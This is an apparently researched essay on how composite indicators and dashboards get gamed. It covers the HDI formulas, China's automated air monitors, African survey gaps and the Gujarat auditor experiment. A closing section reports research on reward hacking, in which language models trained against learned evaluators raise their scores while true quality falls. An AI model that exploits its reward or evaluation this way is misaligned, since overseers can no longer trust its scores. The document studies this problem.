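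The report never discusses manipulation. It comes closest when it recommends that academics and civil society produce their own analyses in areas such as human rights and inequality, where governments may have "real or perceived conflicts of interest". It also recommends that countries publish their definitions, changes of method and breaks in series. That would help outsiders notice a change like the one in Mexico's income survey, but only if the government disclosed it.

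Another recommendation could remove a safeguard. Figures for life satisfaction and loneliness currently come from the Gallup World Poll, a private survey that covers more than 140 countries. The experts want countries to lead more surveys themselves, to reduce the reliance on private data. Official surveys can be larger and open to public scrutiny, but governments would then be collecting the data used to judge them. If Gallup's survey lapsed, there would be nothing to compare the official figures with.

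The experts also want more to depend on the indicators. They want governments to use the dashboard in budgets, and they expect comparisons between countries to create incentives to improve. They call on international lenders to consider the indicators when assessing debt and allocating concessional finance (loans on easier terms than the market offers).

Governments have not yet agreed to any of this. The experts' report appeared on 7 May, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026), and member states began discussing it the same day. Bizikova and Adhikari, who reviewed the early reactions, found commentators split between those who think only a single index can compete with GDP and those who think a single figure would defeat the purpose. A paper sent to member states in September recorded that some governments wanted no headline number, others wanted a few and others a single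 index, according to an update from the United Nations (2026). The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia, with the goal of a General Assembly resolution.

The same paper noted that the new measures could eventually inform decisions on development finance. This would give some governments a reason to game the figures to make their countries look poorer. Voters and investors reward a country for looking prosperous, but cheap loans go mainly to poor countries, so a finance ministry in a country close to the eligibility limit might prefer a survey that finds more deprivation.

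## Does it matter how the indicators are combined?

The UN's experts argued mainly about weights, but a composite also needs a rule for combining its indicators. The rule sets the level of compensation, which is how much a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another. Less compensation makes it harder for a government to hide a neglected area behind high values elsewhere, but it also increases what the government gains by faking the figures for that area.

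### Three formulas and a dashboard

Suppose a composite has three equally weighted indicators, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Formula | Compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ÷ 3 | Full: a gain of 0.1 on one indicator makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × x₃)^(1/3) | Partial: if one score halves, another has to double |
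| Lowest value | The smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃ | None |
| Dashboard | None: publish all three | Up to the reader |

Suppose a city scores 0.9 for health, 0.9 for income and 0.1 for air quality. It could fake its air readings to score 0.4, or raise its health score to 1.0.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True score | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Gain from faking air quality up to 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
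| Gain from raising health to 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean makes a city with terrible air look fairly good. The other two formulas make the problem visible, but faking the air quality score then raises the overall score two and a half to three times as much. The geometric mean depends on the percentage change in each score, so a small rise in air quality adds nine times as much as the same rise in health. When the lie is small, the gain is even slightly larger under the geometric mean than under the lowest value. For example, faking air quality from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.11 under the geometric mean and 0.10 under the lowest value.

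Cleaning the air would earn the same reward as faking the readings. In the earlier model, the split between real effort and gaming depends on how difficult each is. If their relative difficulty is the same for every indicator, changing the formula does not change the split. A formula in which high scores do little to offset low ones therefore works well when the weakest indicators are hard to fake, but badly when the people being judged report those indicators themselves.

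The result also depends on how even the scores are. If a city scores 0.5 on all three indicators, faking one of them up to 0.6 adds 0.03 under either mean but nothing under the lowest value, which won't rise until the city fakes all three. The lowest value is therefore easy to game for places with one particular weakness and hard for places without one. However, if a single trick raises all three scores by 0.1, the composite rises by 0.1 under all three formulas. Auditors can't catch a fake just by checking the lowest score, because a score that has been raised enough is no longer the lowest.

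People may concentrate on weak indicators even under a simple average, if those are easy to improve. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion (2011) recalls a cabinet minister whose president had told him to do something quickly about their country's low Doing Business ranking. The minister picked out the key indicators and improved the ranking markedly with a few simple legislative steps, but he readily admitted that these steps were unlikely to have much effect on the country's development.

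### The Human Development Index since 2010

For its first 20 years, the HDI was an arithmetic mean of scores for health, education and income. In 2010 UNDP switched to a geometric mean. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), who ran the office that produced the index and its statistics, explain the decision in *Measuring Wellbeing*. They wanted a high score in one area to make up for some of a low score in another, because people can often use one advantage to get around the lack of another, as when education helps someone with a disability to communicate. But they did not want it to make up for all of the low score, because schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. Ravallion notes that Segura and Moya had proposed allowing no compensation at all and judging each country by its lowest score.

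Klugman and Kovacevic also had a technical reason for preferring the geometric mean. Under an arithmetic mean, the upper bound of each indicator's range affects its weight, so changing the bound can change the ranking. A geometric mean prevents this as long as no country exceeds the bound, which removes one way of changing the measure in a country's favour. However, the lower bounds become more important, because a country at the minimum on any one component scores zero overall.

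UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the example of Benin, which scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income:

(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515.

The arithmetic mean would be 0.525. The change of formula makes little difference to Benin because its scores are fairly even.

For the education part of the HDI, UNDP returned to an arithmetic mean in 2014, after using a geometric one since 2010. It averages a score for the years of schooling a child starting now can expect (10.4 in Benin) with a score for the years adults have completed (3.2). UNDP's reason is sensible, since many poor countries have few educated adults but are working hard to get every child into school. But an arithmetic mean lets higher expected schooling fully compensate for low adult schooling. This creates an opening for gaming, because expected schooling depends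 on current enrolment and can change quickly, while adult schooling takes a generation to change. One more year of expected schooling would add about 0.012 to Benin's HDI, whether children stayed in school longer or officials exaggerated enrolment.

### What is a year of life worth?

Combining life expectancy with income in one index puts an implicit price on a year of life. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy under the index's new formula. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that increased Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised the country's score.

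The figure for Zimbabwe is so low because the country's recorded income, $176 per person, was barely above the minimum of $163, so its income score was almost zero. Life expectancy was 47, which is 27 years above the minimum of 20. Losing one year of life expectancy would have cut the health score by 3.7%, while about 50 cents more income per person would have raised the income score by the same percentage. Overstating income by a dollar per person would therefore have raised Zimbabwe's HDI as much as two extra years of life expectancy.

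*Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that when the index switched to a geometric mean, the monetary value it implicitly placed on an extra year of life fell in all but eight of 169 countries. That value was already low for poor countries under the old formula. The new formula also put a very high value on extra schooling, many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodríguez (2010), UNDP's head of research for the report, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that these numbers are not the value of anything. He argued that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and is not a formula for social welfare that governments should maximise. On this view, the large differences between countries show only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion (2010) answered in *Human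 Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez could not call trade-offs irrelevant and also criticise the old formula for allowing too much substitution, because substitution is about trade-offs.

Rodríguez's reply is reasonable if nobody acts on the HDI, but once a government wants a higher score, the trade-offs become its incentives, whatever UNDP intended them to mean. Ravallion points out that a policymaker trying to raise any composite on a fixed budget should compare the trade-off between two components with the relative cost of improving them. Someone who planned to cheat would instead compare it with the relative difficulty of faking them.

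The most extreme prices are probably gone, because the minimum income is now $100, well below what most countries record. With UNDP's current formula and figures, a year of life in Benin is worth about $340, or 9% of average income there.

Ravallion preferred another formula, by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which limits substitution within each component and then adds the components up. It values life more evenly across countries, but it lifts Qatar from 38th place to third and drops New Zealand from third to 18th. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, concluded that Chakravarty's approach gives more sensible trade-offs but the HDI gives more sensible rankings. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* reports that the rankings are not very different in most cases. Two formulas can rank countries almost identically and still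 reward very different kinds of gaming. Designers often take similar rankings as evidence that the choice of formula hardly matters, but that may be true only for describing countries.

### Errors near the category boundaries

UNDP also sorts countries into categories, and for most of the index's first two decades there were three: low human development (below 0.5), medium, and high (0.8 and above). The drug company Merck used these categories to set discounts of up to 90% for countries in the low category and 75% for those in the medium one, and Ireland's aid programme focused on the low category. A government whose country scored just above 0.5 could therefore gain from a slightly lower score.

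Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer (2011), in *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error*, tested whether the scores were accurate enough for this, using 99 countries and data from 1990 to 2006. They estimated three separate sources of misclassification:

- Later revisions to the data implied that 11% of countries were in the wrong category. Portugal's score for 1975, for example, was 0.73 in the 2000 report and 0.79 in the 2006 one.
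- Changes to the formula implied that 21% were in the wrong category. Calling this an error is debatable, because UNDP changed the formula to improve it.
- Boundaries that UNDP had left alone when it changed the formula put 34% in the wrong category. Keeping to the original standard would have meant moving them to about 0.55 and 0.70.

In 2006 Uganda counted as medium with a score of 0.502, and Togo as low with 0.495. Given the usual size of data revisions, each had about a 45% chance of belonging in the other's category.

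Wolff and colleagues also noticed that developing countries' scores, fairly evenly spread in 1990, had bunched around 0.5 and 0.8 by 2005–06. Countries crowding at a threshold could produce this pattern, but so could the changes to the formula, and the researchers did not investigate the cause. Better evidence of gaming would be an excess of countries on the side of a boundary that benefits them, like the spike in ambulance response times at eight minutes.

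UNDP responded that its 2010 revision had made the method and the categories robust, according to the Royal Economic Society's *The Questionable Reliability Of International Statistics* (2011). Since 2014, UNDP has used four categories with fixed boundaries at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. Its announcements still use the top boundary. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* (December 2026) projects that the world will reach 0.80 around 2060 instead of 2030.

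These error estimates are for the old arithmetic HDI, in which mistakes in the three components partly cancelled out. A geometric mean magnifies mistakes in the lowest component. If the city's air quality is recorded as 0.10 but is really 0.15, its arithmetic mean is wrong by 0.02, its lowest value by 0.05 and its geometric mean by 0.06. Wolff and colleagues found that data errors were generally larger for poorer countries, which also tend to have the lowest scores. The current formula is therefore probably most sensitive to some of the least reliable figures, where a falsified number would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake.

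### Caps and weights taken from data

A cap limits how much anyone can gain from a single indicator. The HDI counts income only up to $75,000 per person, a level that Norway, Singapore and seven other countries exceeded in 2023. In 2010 UNDP dropped caps and set the upper bound for income at the highest level recorded since 1980, $108,211 in the United Arab Emirates, but it later brought back a cap on income. The HDI also uses the logarithm of income, which works like a gradual cap. Another $1,000 per person adds 0.035 to the income score of a country like Benin, but only 0.003 if income is already $50,000 per person.

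Capping each score works well against the agency in the earlier model that put all its gaming effort into one easily gamed indicator, because it would soon reach the cap. Caps do little to stop someone from faking an improvement in a low score. If each of the city's scores were capped at 0.9, the city would gain nothing by raising health to 1.0, even honestly, but would gain as much as before by faking air quality. Limiting how fast a score can rise would help more. With a limit of 0.05 a year, raising air quality from 0.1 to 0.4 would take six years, though a city that really cleaned its air in one year would wait just as long for full credit.

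Some designers calculate the weights from the data to avoid choosing them. Principal component analysis, a common method, gives more weight to indicators that rise and fall together, on the assumption that they reflect the same underlying quality. In *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) objects that these weights don't necessarily match what matters to people.

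Weights calculated from data also change as behaviour changes. If countries start gaming one indicator, some much more than others, it will track the other indicators less closely and lose weight when statisticians next run the calculation, which is a useful automatic defence. But if the same countries inflate several indicators at once, those indicators will track each other more closely and gain weight. Ravallion describes a related weakness in the Worldwide Governance Indicators, whose weights come from a statistical model that assumes errors in different sources are unrelated. Gaming that affected several sources would break that assumption. Nobody seems to have documented gaming lowering or raising an indicator's weight in a published index, so both effects are predictions from how the methods work.

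JRC also mentions data envelopment analysis, which can give everyone the weights that maximize their score. With no limits on the weights, the city would give air quality zero weight and score 0.9. It would then have no reason to fake its air readings or to clean the air.

### Composite or dashboard?

A dashboard would show the city's 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 side by side, leaving no single number to target. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2022) makes a political case for keeping indicators separate in *Why public policy shouldn’t be guided by master numbers*. She imagines a town deciding whether to fund a library that would make residents better informed but harm their mental health. A single wellbeing score would produce an answer but hide the conflict between these two values, which she thinks residents should debate themselves. Ravallion adds that combining indicators can hide poor performance,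 and that governments usually have to separate a composite into its parts before they can act on it.

Ridgway made the case for a composite in 1956, arguing that people using a list of separate measures still have to weigh them somehow. In a 2021 article for the IMF, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues propose setting the weights by asking the public to choose between hypothetical policies. In a survey covering 136 aspects of wellbeing, the highest weight went to freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power. Long lives and average income each had no more than 54% of that weight, although life expectancy and income are two of the HDI's three components.

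People who use a dashboard rarely say how they weight the indicators. A newspaper that always leads with the worst figure applies the lowest-value rule, while a mayor who quotes only the best figure applies the opposite rule. If a finance ministry allocates grants mainly by looking at income, income has nearly all the effective weight, and cities have the most to gain by gaming the income figure.

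Keeping people unsure of the weights reduces gaming less than one might expect. In the linear model, risk-neutral people game each indicator according to its expected weight. A city that thinks air quality is equally likely to have a weight of zero or two-thirds will fake its air quality data as much as if the weight were known to be one-third.

Nobody appears to have compared a composite with a dashboard of the same indicators under similar stakes, so the choice has to rest on these arguments. When little depends on the figures, a dashboard seems better because it hides less. When money depends on them, the weights should be public even if there is no overall score. People can use published weights to work out which indicators are most worth faking, but auditors can also use them to decide what to check.

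## Which safeguards have been shown to reduce gaming?

The safeguard with the best record is to keep the people being judged from controlling the measurement, and it works as well for one indicator as for many. Examples include NAEP, payroll records for nursing homes and the firm surveys behind B-READY. Some other safeguards, such as setting the weights by lottery, can only be used with several indicators, and there is much less evidence for them.

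### Automatic air monitors in China

Chinese city leaders are more likely to be promoted if they meet clean air targets. Until 2012 their own environmental bureaus collected the pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014 the central government connected the monitoring stations to a network that transmits readings in real time.

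Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and just after this change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the change. The cities were still measuring PM10 with the same equipment, and neither satellite data nor monitors at US consulates showed a jump. The earlier reports must therefore have left out roughly a third of the pollution.

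The central government judged cities by a composite air pollution index that took its value from the worst of three pollutants, which was PM10 more than 90% of the time. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Officials had mostly under-reported PM10, the component that usually set the score, as theory predicts when only the worst value counts.

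Greenstone and colleagues could make separate estimates for 74 cities. Readings jumped in more than 70% of them, and the jump was statistically significant in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities had hidden more. The network was expected to cost more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), but most of that was for equipment to measure pollutants that the stations had not covered before.

### How Chinese cities responded

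Officials who could no longer change the readings could still clean the air around the monitors, which is a form of effort diversion. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to show that automation reduced pollution next to the monitors by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. The effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant, according to a summary of the study in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025). HKUST's *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025) mentions 121 official documents in which 72 cities openly set out measures for the areas near monitors, such as traffic restrictions and limits on burning coal.

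Others tampered with the air reaching the monitors. Caixin Global's *What Bad Air?* (2018) reported that two trucks sprayed mist near two stations in the city of Shaoyang during a spell of smog in late 2017. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2025) describes how officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the monitors, and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low.

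In 2016 the central government tried to prevent tampering by handing the stations over to six private firms that it chose and paid. Each firm covered cities in several provinces, which should have kept it from becoming close to any one city. But Fisman and colleagues found that cities began to buy other equipment and services from the firm that ran their monitors. That firm's chance of winning such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to that of the other five firms, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

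After a city signed one of these contracts, the pollution reported by its stations fell by 3.3 to 5%, while satellite readings for the same places did not change. The city also penalised fewer air polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitor. These distortions are small next to the 35% that automation exposed, so most of the improvement in the data probably remained. They were discovered only because satellites provided another check that no city could influence.

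### Household surveys in Africa

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official records in African countries with independent household surveys. They summarise the results in *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, published by the Center for Global Development. When governments abolished school fees, many began paying schools a grant for each pupil, which gave schools a reason to exaggerate enrolment. The gap between official and survey figures was 2.4 percentage points before the change and then grew by about 10 points.

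Governments misled donors about how many children had been vaccinated. In 2000 Gavi, an international vaccine fund, offered countries a fixed payment for each additional child vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi relied on the countries' own records, which came to overstate coverage by 5% across 41 countries.

The surveys exposed this inflation but did not prevent it, because the money depended on the records. To deter gaming, a donor would have to base its payments on the surveys or penalise large gaps between the surveys and the records. Surveys are also too expensive to run every year in every country. Brenzel (2025) puts the cost of a Demographic and Health Survey, one of the main international household surveys, at $1 million to $12 million.

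Once interviewers are in the home, asking about vaccines as well as schooling adds little cost, so a composite is cheaper to check per indicator than a single indicator is. But anyone who can influence the survey can then influence every component.

### Auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor is a weak safeguard if the auditor's income depends on pleasing the client. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably made the readings up.

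Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator, using all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
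- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, and auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading within the legal limit, often just inside it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. Pollution from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the plants that had the highest readings. Few studies of gaming show that a safeguard improved the outcome the indicator was meant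 to measure.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But under the old rules, a firm already could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and inaccurate auditors risked losing their licences. Those rules achieved little while plants chose and paid their own auditors. The experiment may also have been too short for plants to find another way of rewarding auditors, as Chinese cities did.

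### How much of a composite must auditors check?

Auditing several indicators costs more than auditing one, but auditors do not have to check them all to deter false reporting. Suppose an auditor can check one indicator a year, and the fine for a false figure is $1 million. If a city's bonus depends on a single indicator, a false figure that would add $800,000 to the bonus is certain to be caught and fined. If the bonus depends on ten equally weighted indicators, the same exaggeration in one of them would add only $80,000. The auditor has a one-in-ten chance of picking that indicator, so the expected fine is $100,000, which is still more than the city would gain.

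Auditing one indicator works only if the city can't predict which one the auditor will pick. If the weights are unequal, the auditor should check the heavier indicators more often.

Using more poverty indicators can direct benefits less accurately when corrupt officials decide which households are poor enough to qualify, because it becomes harder for anyone else to verify who is eligible. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites Niehaus and colleagues for this result.

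### Designing a score that is harder to game

Checking the data does not help when people have diverted effort and reported the results honestly. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, collects strategies for designing the score itself. Four of them are particularly relevant to composites. Whether each one needs several indicators follows from how it works:

| Strategy | How it is meant to work | Main drawback | Would it work with one indicator? |
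| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | People cannot aim at a measure they do not know | Leaks, and seems unfair | Yes |
| Randomisation | A lottery decides the weights or the questions | Luck affects the result | Only for questions |
| Diversification | More measures cover more of the goal | Each new measure can be gamed too | No |
| Specification after the fact | The judge chooses the measures or weights after seeing the results | The judge may favour somebody | No, since there would be nothing to choose between |

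Diversification has limits, as Manheim notes, since testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they can cheat on every test.

Specifying a measure after the fact lets a judge drop an indicator that people have obviously gamed, and people who know this could happen have less reason to game it. But this gives the judge the same kind of discretion that World Bank managers used when they looked for data points that would raise China's rank. Manheim suggests choosing a judge with no stake in the result, who may only drop or reweight indicators on a list fixed in advance.

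Manheim also suggests "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people could exploit a measure before introducing it. This takes few resources and works for any number of indicators. It might well have exposed the flaw in India's bank account indicator, which a household can satisfy with an empty account.

### Hidden and random weights

Jeremy Bentham recommended in 1830 that candidates for the civil service not be told which part of a subject the examination would cover, so that they would study all of it. Bevan and Hood drew an analogy with examinations in 2004, when they proposed "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency" for the English health service. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) quote both arguments in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* and work out when they hold.

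Random weights can influence people who dislike risk, but not people who care only about their average reward. Suppose a hospital manager has ten hours to divide between shortening waits and preventing infections, and each hour produces one point on the chosen task. If both tasks have a published weight of one half, the manager scores 5 however they divide the time. A slight preference for working on waits is then enough to make the manager ignore infections.

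If a coin toss at the end of the year gives one task all the weight, spending ten hours on waits will score either 10 or 0, while spending five hours on each task will always score 5. A manager who dislikes risk and has only a slight preference for one task will divide the time fairly evenly.

Ederer and colleagues show that hiding the weights is worthwhile only if three conditions hold: the manager knows better than the employer which task is easier, the manager is risk-averse enough, and the employer needs both tasks done. If any condition is missing, the employer can do better by publishing the weights. Even when all three hold, the manager may want higher pay for taking the risk. Hiding the weights works best when the manager only slightly prefers one task to the other and the measurements are accurate.

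Their model is about dividing effort between tasks, but random weights would also affect faking. Suppose that b = 1 in the earlier model of gaming, and that there are two indicators, one costing 1 to game and the other 0.1. Suppose also that the manager counts half the variance of the reward as a cost.

| Indicators | Weights | Gaming on the first | Gaming on the second | Average score inflation |
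| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs of 1 and 0.1 | One half each | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.75 |
| Costs of 1 and 0.1 | Coin toss | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.40 |
| Both cost 1 | One half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both cost 1 | Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Setting the weights by coin toss cuts inflation from gaming by about half when one indicator is much easier to game than the other, because relying on that indicator becomes risky. It makes no difference when both are equally hard to game, since the manager can avoid the risk by gaming both equally. Random weights therefore help only with the main weakness of composites, an indicator that is easier to game than the rest.

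Random questions can protect a single indicator in a similar way, which is why nobody publishes an exam paper in advance.

### Leaks and fairness

A scoring rule rarely stays secret. Manheim (2018) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that people can work out what counts by seeing who gets rewarded, and that officials who know the rule may have reasons to reveal it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a case from Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme. Camacho and Conover found that the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Leaks also benefit well-connected people, who may not be the people the score is meant to favour.

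Secrecy can also conflict with the law. European data protection rules entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic" behind automated decisions about them. A hospital could also reasonably complain if it lost money because of weights it never saw.

A public lottery avoids some of these problems. A health ministry could publish all the indicators and the odds, then draw the weights in front of witnesses at the end of the year. Nobody could leak the weights beforehand, and the ministry could not choose them to suit a favoured hospital. But a hospital could still lose money through bad luck, which would be hard to defend if the draw gave no weight to the one thing it did exceptionally well.

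### Weights that allow for gaming

As an alternative to secrecy, Björkegren and colleagues tested publishing the rule with weights chosen to still work after people respond to it. They built a smartphone app for an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. It imitated lending apps that predict whether customers will repay a loan from records of their phone use. Borrowers had already learned to game such apps.

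The app recorded how participants normally used their phones, and the researchers used these records to predict characteristics such as income. To measure how hard each behaviour was to game, they paid randomly chosen participants to change it, for example by making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. The average length of calls was also easier to change than how much the length varied.

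The researchers then calculated weights that took these costs into account. They tested the weights by offering participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for instance, a high earner, and varied how much participants knew about the rule. Revealing the rule reduced the accuracy of standard prediction methods by an average of 23%, compared with about 8% for the adjusted weights.

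This is good experimental evidence for the advice in Ball's model to move weight towards components that people find harder to game. The method benefits from having many indicators, because a designer with only one can reduce its weight but can't move that weight to another.

Applying the method to a national index would be difficult. Researchers can measure how hard it is to change texting behavior by paying people to send more texts, but they can't run a similar experiment in which health ministries falsify death records. Designers would have to estimate how hard each figure is to manipulate, using past cases and knowledge of how the figure is produced. The stakes in Kenya were also small, and people with more to gain might have invented forms of manipulation that the researchers had not measured.

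Lenders more often keep their rule secret and refit it as behaviour changes. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, repeated refitting could perform poorly, and the rule sometimes never stabilised.

### Replacing indicators over time

A government can also replace an indicator once people have learned to game it. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied this in a US job training programme that ran under the Job Training Partnership Act until 2000. Training agencies could earn bonuses for the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the programme, and the agencies had some control over that date. They could immediately release a trainee who had found work, and keep an unemployed one enrolled in case they found a job later.

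The US Department of Labor limited how long agencies could delay, and later switched to measuring employment about three months after trainees left. The new measure was sensible because it addressed a specific trick and came closer to the goal of lasting work.

In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), Courty and Marschke tested whether a measure's link to the true goal, in this case raising trainees' earnings, weakens once agencies are rewarded for the measure, and they found evidence that it does. Suppose that, before the reward, an agency with a job placement rate ten percentage points higher than another's also raises its trainees' average earnings by $500 more. If the same difference in placement rates goes with only $200 more after the reward begins, the placement rate has become a worse guide to the goal. The test works for a single measure or for each component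 of a composite, but it requires data from before the reward and a separate estimate of the goal.

Replacing an indicator does not always reduce gaming. Soviet planners replaced indicators for decades without stopping the gaming, and scores on Kentucky's new school tests were severely inflated within two years. Replacement also breaks the time series, which makes it harder to tell whether anything has improved.

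Replacing an indicator is easier in a composite, because a designer can change one in ten and still compare the other nine with earlier years. Designers would also benefit from collecting the old indicator for a while without rewarding it. If it suddenly gets worse, as recorded lifestyle advice did when the English health service stopped paying for it, some of the earlier improvement may have been only in the records.

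## Are machine-learned evaluators with many criteria harder to game?

The evidence so far suggests that machine-learned evaluators with many criteria are mostly no harder to game. AI developers now often train language models against long lists of written criteria, and in several experiments from 2026 the score kept rising while independent judges found the answers getting worse. Combining several evaluators helps when their mistakes differ, and a better formula for combining criteria recovers part of the lost quality. These experiments isolate the effect of the target better than most of the evidence from governments, because researchers can train the same model twice and change only the target.

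This kind of gaming can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever earned a higher score, whether a better answer or a habit that the evaluator wrongly rewards.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model is a learned evaluator that developers use to train another model. To build one, they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train the reward model to score each answer so that the difference between the scores predicts people's choice. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer the first answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers. If the first answer scores 2 points higher, the formula predicts that about 88% of people will prefer it.

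Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods can produce answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

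In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage this does. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score as an independent check.

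The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. True quality therefore peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline. Larger proxies and more training data both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

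The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, so the decline came entirely from what the proxies had failed to learn. Human raters disagree and have biases, which should make real training harder. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later research found the same rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. It adds that Gao and colleagues never found an exact law for how much adding data helps.

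### When the reward leaves something out

A reward model can also fail because it scores only some of the things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how harmful this can be. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but an AI system's reward depends on fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another.

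If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the reward omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could still increase the reward by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

Their main theorem goes further, showing that optimising an incomplete reward eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, however good the starting point. This needs two more assumptions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is true, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm.

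Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the others, so welfare is 16. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, welfare can at first rise to 20, when all four are at 5. But the reward is highest when diversity and community wellbeing have fallen to zero, and welfare is then about 14.1.

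| What the reward covers | Final state | Final welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attribute | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10.0 |
| Two attributes | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Three attributes | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
| All four, equally weighted | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 |
| All four, one with ten times the weight | 9.9, 1, 1, 1 | 12.8 |

Adding attributes helps in this example, but only because the omitted ones stop falling at zero. If community wellbeing could keep getting worse, and each fall freed more resources for the rest, covering three of the four attributes would offer no lasting protection. The theorem no longer applies when the reward covers every attribute, but full coverage isn't enough by itself. In the last row, badly wrong weights do more harm than leaving out one attribute.

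The theorem also assumes that the system really improves whatever it is rewarded for. It covers diverted effort but not false reporting, so a complete list of attributes could still fail if some of the measurements were easy to fake.

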